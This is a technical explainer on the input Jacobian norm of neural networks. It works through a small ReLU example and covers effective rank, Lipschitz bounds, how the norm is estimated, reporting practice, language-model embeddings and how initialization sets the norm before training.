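# Input Jacobian norms in trained neural networks: what they measure and whether training collapses input sensitivity

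## What the input Jacobian is and what its norm measures

A neural network is a function that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (such as the pixels of an image) into an output (such as a score for each of ten categories). Its input Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of its activations or outputs with respect to its input, evaluated at one input. Each entry measures how fast one activation (a number computed inside the network) or one output changes as one number in the input changes. The norm of the matrix combines these rates into a single number that measures how strongly the network responds to a small change in its input.

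Researchers have both controlled this norm and measured it. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, used it to define a hidden representation's sensitivity and penalised it during training to get features that stay stable under tiny perturbations. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, applied a similar penalty to the network's outputs to make image classifiers more robust. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured the norm in thousands of classifiers trained without such a penalty. Without a penalty, the norm depends on the network's starting weights and on how gradient descent changes them. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the error on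 training examples.

### Building the matrix from the layers

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies an incoming vector by a weight matrix $W$, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies a fixed activation function to each resulting number (a pre-activation). ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The hidden activations are the outputs of the layers between input and output, one per hidden neuron. In a classifier, the last layer usually has no activation function and produces logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

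The input-to-hidden Jacobian contains the derivatives of one hidden layer's activations with respect to the input, and the input-to-output Jacobian contains the derivatives of the network's outputs. The outputs may be logits or probabilities. The Jacobians of logits and probabilities can differ a great deal, so a reported norm should be labeled with the one used.

Both follow from the chain rule. Change the input by a small vector $\delta x$. The first layer's pre-activations change by $W_1\,\delta x$, and the activation function then multiplies each neuron's change by the slope of the curve at that neuron's current pre-activation. Put those slopes on the diagonal of a matrix $D_1$ and the hidden activations change by $D_1W_1\,\delta x$. Every further layer adds another pair of factors on the left:

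$$J^{(\ell)} = D_\ell W_\ell \cdots D_2W_2\,D_1W_1, \qquad J^{\text{logit}} = W_L D_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots D_1W_1 .$$

The biases don't appear in the product, but they affect it through the $D$ matrices because they help determine where on its activation curve each neuron sits. With ReLU, every slope is zero or one, so a neuron is either off, which zeroes its row, or on, which leaves its row unchanged. Novak and colleagues explain that a ReLU network therefore divides the input space into regions and is an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) within each of them, so the Jacobian is constant within a region and jumps at its border.

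A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons, two logits and no biases:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

At the input $(1,2)$ the pre-activations are $2$, $2$ and $-1$. ReLU turns them into $(2,2,0)$, so neuron 3 is off. The logits are $(4,2)$ and the softmax probabilities about 0.88 and 0.12. If class 1 is the correct one, the margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit) is 2. The slopes are 1, 1 and 0, and the two Jacobians are

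$$D_1W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2D_1W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 therefore raises logit 1 by 0.2 and leaves logit 2 unchanged. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises both logits by 0.1.

The Jacobian and its norm depend on the input as well as the weights. At $(-2,-1)$, for example, all three neurons are off, so both logits and every entry of both Jacobians are zero. Any norm quoted for "the network" is therefore an average or a maximum over some set of inputs.

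### Singular values, norms and effective rank

With two inputs, all input changes of length one form a circle, and a matrix turns that circle into an ellipse. The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of the matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches a set of mutually perpendicular input directions. The logit Jacobian above has singular values 2.29 and 0.87. It stretches most along the direction $(0.85, 0.53)$ and least along the perpendicular one, $(-0.53, 0.85)$.

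The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 2.29 for the logit Jacobian, and measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. It is $\sqrt{4+1+0+1}=\sqrt6$, or 2.45, for the logit Jacobian and $\sqrt5$, or 2.24, for the hidden Jacobian, whose singular values are 2 and 1. The Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm and at most $\sqrt r$ times it, where $r$ is the rank, the number of non-zero singular values.

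Rank is a crude count, because a direction stretched by a factor of 0.001 counts as much as one stretched by 100. An effective rank replaces it with a graded count. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, a paper whose larger subject is consciousness, uses the participation ratio,

$$\rho(J)=\frac{\left(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. It equals the rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal, approaches 1 when one of them dwarfs the rest, and does not change when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. For the logit Jacobian it is $36/28$, or 1.29.

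Other papers define effective rank with a different formula. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) follows Roy and Vetterli in dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares $p_i$, then taking the exponential of the shares' entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$. This gives 1.80 for the logit Jacobian. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses eigenvalues instead of singular values in the entropy formula, and proves that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy version for the same shares. With the squared singular values as the eigenvalues, the entropy version gives 1.46. The same two-by-two matrix therefore has an effective rank of 1.29, 1.46 or 1.80, depending on the formula. The measures usually rise and fall together, but values from different papers can be compared only if they were computed with the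 same formula.

Size and effective rank can change separately. Multiplying the small network's output weights by 0.01 collapses its sensitivity, reducing the logit Jacobian's norm a hundredfold to 0.02, but leaves the effective rank at 1.29. If the Jacobian's rows were instead $(\sqrt6,0)$ and $(0,0)$, its Frobenius norm would be 2.45, as before the scaling, but the outputs would not respond to $x_2$ at all. This loss of rank cannot be detected from the norm. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) increases a Jacobian norm to train models of controlled systems to stay responsive to their control inputs. It warns that the Frobenius norm pools all directions and so cannot ensure a response in each.

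### From one input to a whole region

The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity over a region rather than at a single input. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points in the region. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) uses the standard result that this constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over the function's domain. In the small network, the spectral norm is largest where $x_1>x_2>0$ and all three neurons are on. It is 2.41 there, compared with 2.29 at $(1,2)$, so the Lipschitz constant over the whole plane is 2.41.

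Large networks have too many regions to check, and computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so researchers bound it instead. The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian over a sample of inputs is a lower bound. The usual upper bound, given in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices. It holds for networks whose activation functions never increase the difference between two inputs. For the small network, the product is $2.30\times1.73=3.99$. This bound is loose because it assumes that $W_1$ and $W_2$ stretch the same direction most and that no neuron is off.

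The product of the layers' weight norms becomes a looser upper bound as depth increases. Khromov and Singh trained a classifier on two-dimensional points, a case small enough to scan densely. The largest Jacobian norm was 135.8 on the training points and 144.2 in a scan of a million points, while the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet50, a fifty-layer image classifier, their upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. A growing product of weight norms is therefore poor evidence of how the network behaves near real images, and the lower bound from sampled points is a much better guide.

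Geometric complexity averages the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian over the training inputs. Khromov and Singh warn that such an average can be far below the maximum, because a network may be flat around most of its data and steep at a few points.

### Why the Frobenius norm measures average sensitivity

The Frobenius norm owes its popularity to an identity about noise. Add to the input a random vector $\delta$ whose coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance $e$. For small noise the output changes by about $J\delta$, so output $i$ changes by $\sum_j J_{ij}\delta_j$. Squaring gives

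$$\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}\delta_j\Big)^2=\sum_{j,k}J_{ij}J_{ik}\,\delta_j\delta_k .$$

Now average over the noise. Where $j\neq k$ the average of $\delta_j\delta_k$ is zero, because the coordinates are independent and centred. Where $j=k$ it is $e$. What remains for output $i$ is $e\sum_jJ_{ij}^2$, and summing over the outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2\;\approx\; e\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

Novak and colleagues derive this for class probabilities, and the same steps work for logits or hidden activations. The derivation uses only the variances of the noise components and the fact that they are uncorrelated, so the noise does not have to be Gaussian.

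When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate ($e=0.01$), the expected squared change in the small network at $(1,2)$ is 0.05 for the hidden layer and 0.06 for the logits. In a ReLU network the approximation is exact as long as the noise doesn't switch any neuron on or off. Neuron 3 turns on only if $x_1$ gains more than 1 on $x_2$, which is a seven-standard-deviation event at this noise level. At a standard deviation of 1 it happens about a quarter of the time, and the approximation becomes unreliable. The Jacobian norm therefore measures sensitivity to small disturbances, and how small they must be depends on the distance to the nearest border.

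The average and worst-case stretch can differ more as the number of input coordinates grows. For $d$ input coordinates, the mean squared stretch along a random direction is $\|J\|_F^2/d$. For the small network this is 3, which gives a typical stretch of 1.73, between its singular values of 0.87 and 2.29. An ImageNet-sized image has 150,528 input coordinates. A Jacobian with one singular value of 10 and the rest zero would shrink random noise on that image to about a fortieth of its length, while amplifying one particular pattern tenfold.

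The norm also depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from the range 0–1 to the range 0–255 divides the norm by 255 without changing the classifier's behaviour, so comparing norms between networks makes sense only when their inputs use the same scale.

### Reading the norm neuron by neuron

The squared Frobenius norm of a hidden Jacobian is the sum of the squared lengths of its rows, with one row per neuron. Moon (2025), in *From Black-Box to White-Box*, calls a row's squared length the neuron's controllability, a term borrowed from control engineering. It measures how easily small input changes move the neuron. In the small network at $(1,2)$, the three neurons have controllabilities of 4, 1 and 0, which add up to the squared norm of 5.

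Moon pairs controllability with observability, the squared length of the derivative of the outputs with respect to one neuron. Here the observabilities of the three neurons are 1, 2 and 1. Neuron 2 is harder to move than neuron 1 but has more effect on the logits. Neuron 3 would affect logit 2 if it moved, but no small change to this input moves it. At $(2,1)$ neuron 3 is on and has a controllability of 2, so zero controllability at one input does not mean that a neuron is dead.

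Moon's examples are about as small. In a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and the activation function GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, controllabilities at the input $(0.3,-0.2)$ ranged from 0.020 to 0.470. Moon then moved the input to $(-2,-2)$, where many neurons are on the flat part of the GELU curve, and reported that the highest value fell to 0.110. The printed weights give a lower value. With them, that neuron's pre-activation is $-0.9$, where GELU's slope is about $-0.055$, and its controllability is about 0.002. The drop is therefore larger than Moon reported, and it shows that a neuron can become nearly unresponsive without any change in its weights, because its activation function is nearly flat at the new input. Moon presents the framework as preliminary and local to a chosen input, and does not test it on a network of practical size.

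### Two derivatives that are easily mistaken for it

The input Jacobian describes how a network's output changes as the input varies and the weights stay fixed. Training instead uses the gradient of the loss, the error score that training lowers, with respect to the weights, while the input stays fixed. Matzakos (2026), in *Activation Saturation and Floquet Spectrum Collapse in Neural ODEs*, explicitly distinguishes the two because "vanishing gradients", a familiar obstacle to training, concerns the weights, whereas flat activation functions weaken a trained network's response to inputs even if training went well.

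The loss gradient for an early layer, like the input Jacobian, depends on the $W$ and $D$ matrices of the later layers, and *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from that dependence. But the loss gradient also contains the error at the output, which can shrink toward zero even when those matrices do not. Suppose class 1 is correct in the small network and the loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Multiplying the output weights by ten raises the logits to 40 and 20, so the network gives class 1 a probability of almost 1, and the loss gradient for each weight matrix drops below $10^{-7}$. The same change raises the norm of the logit Jacobian from 2.45 to 24.5, so tiny weight gradients are not evidence that a network has stopped responding to its input.

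Another matrix contains the derivatives of the outputs, rather than the loss, with respect to the weights. Balduzzi calls it the parameter Jacobian. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) uses it to analyse how readily a network can still learn new tasks.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, study a matrix further removed from the input Jacobian, the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial weights. It describes how a small change to the initial weights alters the weights at the end of training. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on small images of digits and differentiated through the whole run. Of the 4,810 singular values, about 3,000 were extremely close to one, roughly 500 were larger and some 750 were clearly smaller. Along the directions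 with values near one, a small change to the initial weights came through training almost unchanged, and these directions had virtually no effect on predictions for ordinary test images. Singular values that stayed near one would be a striking finding for an input Jacobian, but in a training Jacobian they mostly mean that training barely changed those combinations of weights.

A trained model's input Jacobian can be nonzero even when its final weights don't depend on their initial values. Suppose the model $y=wx$ is fitted to data on the line $y=3x$. With a small enough step size, gradient descent converges to $w=3$ from every starting value, so the derivative of the final weight with respect to the initial weight is zero, but the input Jacobian of the trained model is 3.

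### What training might do to the norm

If a classifier's logit Jacobian were zero at every possible input, all inputs would get the same logits and the classifier would be useless. Rifai and colleagues make the corresponding point about their penalty, which on its own would produce a constant representation and so needs a second objective to counter it. But a network can be nearly flat around each training example and steep between classes, so the claim worth testing is that training lowers the norm at or near the data, for a named layer or output, relative to its value before training. Even this decrease is far from guaranteed, since Khromov and Singh found that the sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rose during ordinary training without any penalty.

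The norm can stay the same through training even if the network's internal structure changes. In the small network, moving the input from $(1,2)$ to $(2,1)$ switches on neuron 3 and changes the logit Jacobian from rows $(2,1)$, $(0,1)$ to rows $(2,1)$, $(1,0)$. Logit 2, which responded only to $x_2$, now responds only to $x_1$, and the participation ratio drops from 1.29 to 1.06. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt6$ at both inputs, so a training run that replaced one matrix with the other would not change it either. Even every singular value of the whole network would not show whether its internal structure survived. Rosseau and colleagues point out that a layer that expands its input can cancel against one that contracts it, so that the product preserves all lengths while the activations in between are badly distorted.

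## How the norm is estimated

The small network's logit Jacobian has four entries, so its norms take only a few lines of arithmetic. An ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes and 150,528 input coordinates has a Jacobian of about 150 million entries at every input, and studying sensitivity usually requires the norm at thousands of inputs. Computing every entry gives the exact norm but takes a lot of computation. Multiplying the Jacobian by a few random vectors takes much less computation but adds sampling error. A third method runs the network on noisy inputs and requires no derivatives.

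### The exact Jacobian

Automatic differentiation, the software technique that computes gradients during training, multiplies the Jacobian by a vector, one layer at a time, without building the Jacobian directly. A backward pass starts with one weight per output and works from the last layer to the first. In the small network at $(1,2)$, the weights $(1,0)$ select logit 1. Multiplying by $W_2$ gives $(1,1,0)$, $D_1$ leaves this unchanged because neurons 1 and 2 are on, and $W_1$ turns it into $(2,1)$, the first row of the Jacobian. A forward-mode pass starts from an input direction. The direction $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,0,1)$ after $W_1$, $(2,0,0)$ after $D_1$ and $(2,0)$ after $W_2$, which is the first column.

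Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output or one forward-mode pass per input coordinate. With 784 input pixels and ten logits, ten backward passes take less computation. For a hidden layer of 4,096 neurons with the same input, forward mode takes less because it needs only 784 passes.

Some networks are too large for either method. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2024) gives the example of a network that removes noise from 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour images. It has 3,145,728 inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian at a single image would fill nearly 40 terabytes. A program that needs only the Frobenius norm can avoid storing the whole matrix by adding up the squared length of each row and then discarding the row, but it still needs more than three million backward passes per image.

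### Random projection

A backward pass can start from random output weights instead of picking out one output. Let $v$ be a vector with one random entry per output, where the entries are independent and have mean zero and variance one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|^2=\|J\|_F^2 .$$

The proof uses the same cancellation as the noise identity, applied to the outputs. The method is Hutchinson's trace estimator, which estimates the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, applied here to $JJ^\top$.

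The simplest choice for the entries is random signs. In the small network, the vector $(1,1)$ adds the two rows of the Jacobian and gives $(2,2)$, with squared length 8. The vector $(1,-1)$ subtracts the second row from the first and gives $(2,0)$, with squared length 4. The other two sign vectors flip the signs of these results, which leaves the squared lengths unchanged. The mean squared length over all four vectors is therefore 6, which equals the true squared norm of the Jacobian.

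Hoffman and colleagues use random vectors $\hat v$ of length one instead. With $C$ outputs, each squared entry of such a vector averages $1/C$, so the identity needs a factor of $C$:

$$\|J\|_F^2=C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat v^\top J\|^2 .$$

The paper's algorithm draws a vector with one Gaussian number per logit, divides it by its length and takes its dot product with the logits. A backward pass gives the derivative of this dot product with respect to the input. The squared length of the derivative, times $C$, is one estimate, and the algorithm averages these estimates over projections and over a batch of inputs. Each projection needs only one backward pass for the whole batch, because the program can sum the images' dot products and each image's pixels normally affect only its own term. The paper's sampling formula leaves out the factor $C$, although the identity and the algorithm both include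 it. Code that followed that formula would average 3 instead of 6 on the small network.

Hoffman and colleagues also derive the variance of a single estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{2C}{C+2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(JJ^\top JJ^\top\right)-\frac{2}{C+2}\,\|J\|_F^4 .$$

For the small network the trace is 28, so the variance is $28-18=10$ and the standard deviation is 3.2, around a mean of 6. Sign vectors have a standard deviation of only 2 for this network. Gaussian vectors without the rescaling have one of 7.5, because their random length adds noise.

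The trace in this formula is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, which equals $\|J\|_F^4/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the participation ratio from the previous section. Dividing the variance by the squared mean therefore gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\text{mean}^2}=\frac{2}{C+2}\left(\frac{C}{\rho}-1\right).$$

The estimate is exact when all $C$ singular values are equal and noisiest when the Jacobian has rank one. In a ten-class classifier with a rank-one Jacobian, the standard deviation of an estimate from one projection is 122% of the true value. Reducing it to 10% takes 150 projections, compared with 17 when the participation ratio is 5. If training reduces the effective rank, the same number of projections gives a noisier measurement at the end of training than at the start.

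For ten classes, the exact calculation takes only ten passes, so random projection is a poor way to measure the norm at one input. It is useful when the network has many outputs or when the norm is averaged over many inputs. If 1,000 images have similar norms, one projection each gives their mean squared norm to within about 4%, even if the Jacobians have rank one. Hoffman and colleagues used the estimator as a training penalty with batches of 100 images. Averaging also explains why a single projection gave them nearly the same accuracy and norm as the exact Jacobian.

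The averaging has to come before the square root, because averaging the roots underestimates the norm. In the small network, the roots of 8 and 4 average 2.41, but the true norm is 2.45. A maximum over inputs needs exact norms, because a maximum of estimates favours inputs whose random projection happened to come out high and so is an overestimate.

### Noise instead of derivatives

Scarvelis and Solomon avoid derivatives by using the noise identity in reverse. They run the network on $x$ and on $x+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ per coordinate, and rescale the squared change:

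$$\|J\|_F^2\approx\frac{1}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)\|^2 .$$

Each estimate requires two runs of the network, and the run on the clean input can be reused for every noise draw. The method also works on a model that a researcher can query but not differentiate.

The error bound in Scarvelis and Solomon's theorem is weaker than it should be. The theorem puts the difference between $s^2\|J\|_F^2$ and the expected squared change at order $s^2$. But $s^2\|J\|_F^2$ is itself of order $s^2$, so an error of that size could be as large as the quantity being estimated, however small the noise. Their proof reaches a remainder of order $s^3$ and then loosens it. A longer Taylor expansion gives a better answer for a smooth network:

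$$f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)=J\epsilon+\tfrac12H(\epsilon,\epsilon)+\tfrac16T(\epsilon,\epsilon,\epsilon)+\dots,$$

where $H$ and $T$ contain the second and third derivatives. Squaring the right-hand side produces $\|J\epsilon\|^2$, which averages to $s^2\|J\|_F^2$. The next term, the product of $J\epsilon$ and $H(\epsilon,\epsilon)$, is cubic in the noise. It changes sign when $\epsilon$ does, so it averages to zero. The first terms that survive are of order $s^4$, and dividing by $s^2$ leaves an error of order $s^2$ in the estimated squared norm. The function $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$ confirms this. Its squared derivative is 4 and the estimator's expected value is $4+3s^2$, or 4.03 at $s=0.1$.

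ReLU networks need a separate argument because they have no second derivative at the borders between regions. Away from the borders, the estimator's expected value is almost exact for small noise. The share of inputs close enough to a border for the noise to cross it is roughly proportional to $s$, and each of these inputs contributes an error of order $s^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the error is therefore of order $s^3$ before dividing by $s^2$ and of order $s$ afterward.

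Shrinking the noise reduces this error only up to a point. Computers usually store activations with about seven significant digits, so if the logits are near 10, rounding errors are around $10^{-6}$. If the noise changes the logits by no more than that, the measured difference is meaningless.

The estimate also has sampling error. For small noise, each draw acts as a Gaussian projection on the input side, with a relative variance of $2/\rho$, so a rank-one Jacobian needs about 200 draws for 10% accuracy. Scarvelis and Solomon say that one draw per step is enough in training, where many steps average out the noise. They tested their noise-based penalty with ten draws per step, on problems with two and five input coordinates and known exact solutions. The learned function was about as accurate as with a penalty computed from the Jacobian, and training took about 45 minutes instead of two hours.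 These results support using noise in a penalty, but they don't show that one draw measures the norm well.

### Power iteration for the spectral norm

Power iteration finds the largest singular value, which none of these random estimates gives. It starts with any input direction $v$ of length one. A forward-mode pass computes $Jv$, and a backward pass starting from $Jv$ computes $J^\top Jv$. This vector, divided by its length, becomes the new $v$, and the process repeats. Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along the most sensitive direction by $\sigma_1^2$ and the rest by smaller factors, so $v$ turns toward that direction and the length of $Jv$ approaches the spectral norm.

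In the small network, starting from $(1,0)$, the successive lengths are 2, 2.280 and 2.288, the last of which is correct to three decimals. Each round multiplies the unwanted part of $v$ by $\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2$, which is 0.15 here, so convergence slows when the two largest singular values are close. The length of $Jv$ cannot exceed the spectral norm, so stopping early always gives an underestimate.

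Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, apply power iteration to single layers, including convolutional layers, whose matrices are often too large to write out. For a layer $f(x)=Mx+b$, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2$ is $M^\top Mx$, so ordinary gradient code can carry out a full round of the iteration. An earlier version of the Khromov and Singh paper discussed above, *Some Intriguing Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023), reports that power iteration was in some cases almost ten times faster than the standard library routine.

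A researcher can compute an effective rank from the Frobenius and spectral norms without computing all the singular values. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) divide the squared Frobenius norm by the squared spectral norm, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$, and average the result over inputs. For the small network at $(1,2)$ this ratio is $6/5.24$, or 1.15, which adds a fourth value to the three in the previous section.

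### How tight the Lipschitz bounds are

In Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional problem from the previous section, the sampled lower bound on the Lipschitz constant was 6% below the value from dense sampling, while the upper bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms, was 2.7 times that value. The training set had 45 points from three overlapping clouds, and the network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its output changed fastest near the boundaries between classes, which ran close to training points, so sampling only at those points gave nearly the maximum. Doubling the width of the densely sampled square didn't raise the maximum.

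For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training, and the bounds ended up about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Dense sampling is impossible on ImageNet, so Khromov and Singh looked for inputs near the data with higher norms. They took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the highest norms in a smaller network, ResNet18, and computed a million weighted averages of them. The averages had higher norms than ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. Evaluating the lower bound on all 1.2 million training images would take almost as much compute as training the network, so they used 200,000 images for ResNet50.

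Scaman and Virmaux proposed a tighter upper bound, SeqLip. It finds the on/off pattern of the neurons between two layers that gives the largest spectral norm, rather than assuming that successive layers stretch the same direction most. For the small network, this means computing the spectral norm of $W_2DW_1$ for all eight patterns. The largest is 2.41, with all three neurons on. This is the exact Lipschitz constant, whereas the product bound is 3.99. In a deeper network, SeqLip splits each inner weight matrix between its two neighbouring activation layers, maximises over each activation layer separately and multiplies the results. The result is still a valid upper bound, but each split loosens it somewhat, and it may include patterns that no input produces.

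Scaman and Virmaux compared the bounds on ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer. With only two inputs, a grid search comes close to the true constant.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Largest norm on the data | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 10.0 | 17.1 |

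At ten layers, SeqLip cuts the upper bound almost eightfold, but the bound is still about 144 times too high. The largest norm on the data is between 5% and 41% too low, so the sampled bound is not always as close as in Khromov and Singh's example. The gap was wider on image classifiers. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, the largest norm on the data was 38, but a random search over inputs found a point with a norm of 108. The search could move away from real images, whereas Khromov and Singh's blends stayed fairly close to them. Sampling therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the maximum near the data, but the norm could be larger elsewhere.

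SeqLip's guarantee holds only for layers small enough to check every on/off pattern of their neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million patterns, and each further neuron doubles the number. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the worst pattern by gradient ascent, which may miss it, so the result is no longer a certified bound. On AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, this version also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. It lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million, which is still too high to be informative. Khromov and Singh did not use the tighter methods available in 2023 because those methods required so much computation that they were limited to small data sets such as MNIST or, at most, CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

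### What a report of a norm must state

Two papers can correctly report very different norms for the same network. A reported norm can be compared with others only if the report gives the following details.

- The layer, and for outputs whether they are logits or probabilities. In the small network at $(1,2)$ the norm is 2.45 for the logits and 0.30 for the probabilities. Raising $x_2$ moves both logits equally and leaves the probabilities alone, yet it accounts for 2 of the 6 units of squared logit norm.
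- The inputs, including how many there were and whether they came from the training set, the test set or somewhere else.
- The scaling of the inputs. Hoffman and colleagues divided the pixels of MNIST images by 0.3081 and found an average norm of 32.9 for a classifier trained without any penalty. In units of the original 0–1 pixels, the same classifier has a norm of about 107.
- The mode of any normalisation layers. Batch normalisation rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch during training and stored averages afterwards. In training mode an image's logits depend on the other images in the batch, and a batched backward pass mixes their derivatives.
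- Whether the figure is a mean or a maximum over inputs, and for a mean, whether it averages norms or squared norms.
- The estimator, with the number of projections, noise draws or power iterations per input, and the size of the noise if there was any.
- The number of training runs with different random seeds. The figure of 32.9 has a 95% confidence interval of ±3.3 over five runs, so a 10% difference between two single runs may be chance.

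### Language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens are discrete, so the output has no derivative with respect to them. But the model first replaces each token with a vector from a learned table, called the token's embedding, and the later layers compute the output from these vectors. Researchers can therefore differentiate the output with respect to the embeddings.

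Walker and colleagues did this for a one-layer transformer that they trained on modular arithmetic. They summed the rows of the Jacobian of the map from the embedding to the last token's logits, which takes a single backward pass with a weight of 1 on every logit. On the small two-output network, this pass is the projection with the sign vector $(1,1)$, which gave 8 when the true value was 6. One pass was enough for Walker and colleagues because they wanted the direction of the summed vector, but estimating the norm requires averaging over passes with random signs.

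When the inputs are embeddings, the norm depends on a scale that training sets, whereas the data set fixes the scale of pixels. If a model's first weight matrix reads the embeddings directly, multiplying the embedding table by 10 and dividing that matrix by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the norm by 10. Raw norms are therefore hard to compare between two language models, or between two stages in the training of one. Measuring each disturbance as a fraction of the typical embedding length removes this ambiguity. The squared norm also adds up contributions from every token in the context, so a report should give the context length and say which positions the norm covers.

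Vocabularies often have tens of thousands of tokens, with one logit each, so computing the exact logit Jacobian takes a lot of compute and random projection is an attractive alternative. The product bound is not available for standard transformers because, as Khromov and Singh note, the Lipschitz constant of a standard attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, is infinite when its inputs are unrestricted. For transformers they report only the lower bound from sampled inputs.

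A slightly perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so a user could not produce it by typing. Replacing one token with another moves the embedding by a fixed vector $\delta$, and $J\delta$ predicts the resulting change in the logits only if the network is close to linear over that distance. One can test this linearity by replacing the token and comparing the actual change in the logits with $J\delta$.

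## What sets the norm before training

A network with random weights already has a Jacobian norm before training. Judging whether training collapsed or preserved sensitivity means comparing the final norm with this initial norm. The initial norm can be large, moderate or almost zero, depending on the variance of the random weights, the activation function, the number of layers and how they connect. For ReLU networks, a short calculation gives its expected value.

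### The calculation, layer by layer

Take a ReLU network without biases, with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero. In a layer with $n$ inputs, let the weights have variance $s/n$, so that $s$ describes their size in a way that is comparable across widths. Suppose that $J$ is the input-to-hidden Jacobian of a layer with $n$ neurons and that the next layer has $m$ neurons and weight matrix $W$. Each row of $WJ$ is a random combination of the rows of $J$. The cross terms average to zero, as in the noise identity, so the row's expected squared length is $(s/n)\|J\|_F^2$. There are $m$ rows, and ReLU zeroes half of them on average:

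$$\mathbb{E}\,\|DWJ\|_F^2=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{n}\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

Each further layer of equal width therefore multiplies the expected squared norm by $s/2$. Starting from the input, whose Jacobian with respect to itself is the identity matrix, the intermediate widths cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^{(\ell)}\|_F^2=n_\ell\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^{\ell},\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|J^{\text{logit}}\|_F^2=C\,s\left(\frac{s}{2}\right)^{L-1}.$$

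Here $n_\ell$ is the width of hidden layer $\ell$, $C$ is the number of logits and $L$ is the number of weight matrices. The factor for the logits is $s$ instead of $s/2$ because no ReLU follows the last matrix.

At $s=2$, the expected squared norm at a hidden layer equals the layer's width, regardless of depth. A layer of 1,000 neurons has a norm of about 32 and a layer of 100 neurons a norm of about 10, although the average neuron is equally sensitive in both. Comparing layers of different width therefore requires dividing the squared norm by the number of neurons. For ten logits, the expected squared norm is 20, however many pixels or hidden neurons the network has.

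Small departures from $s=2$ compound with depth. Over 20 layers, $s=2.2$ multiplies the norm by about 2.6 and $s=1.8$ multiplies it by about 0.35. Over 100 layers, the factors are about 117 and 0.005. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) lists PyTorch's default initialization as equivalent to $s=1/3$. With that default, the norm at a ReLU network's fifth hidden layer starts about 90 times smaller than at $s=2$. If training brought both networks to the same final norm, it could rise sharply in the network with the PyTorch default and fall in the one with $s=2$.

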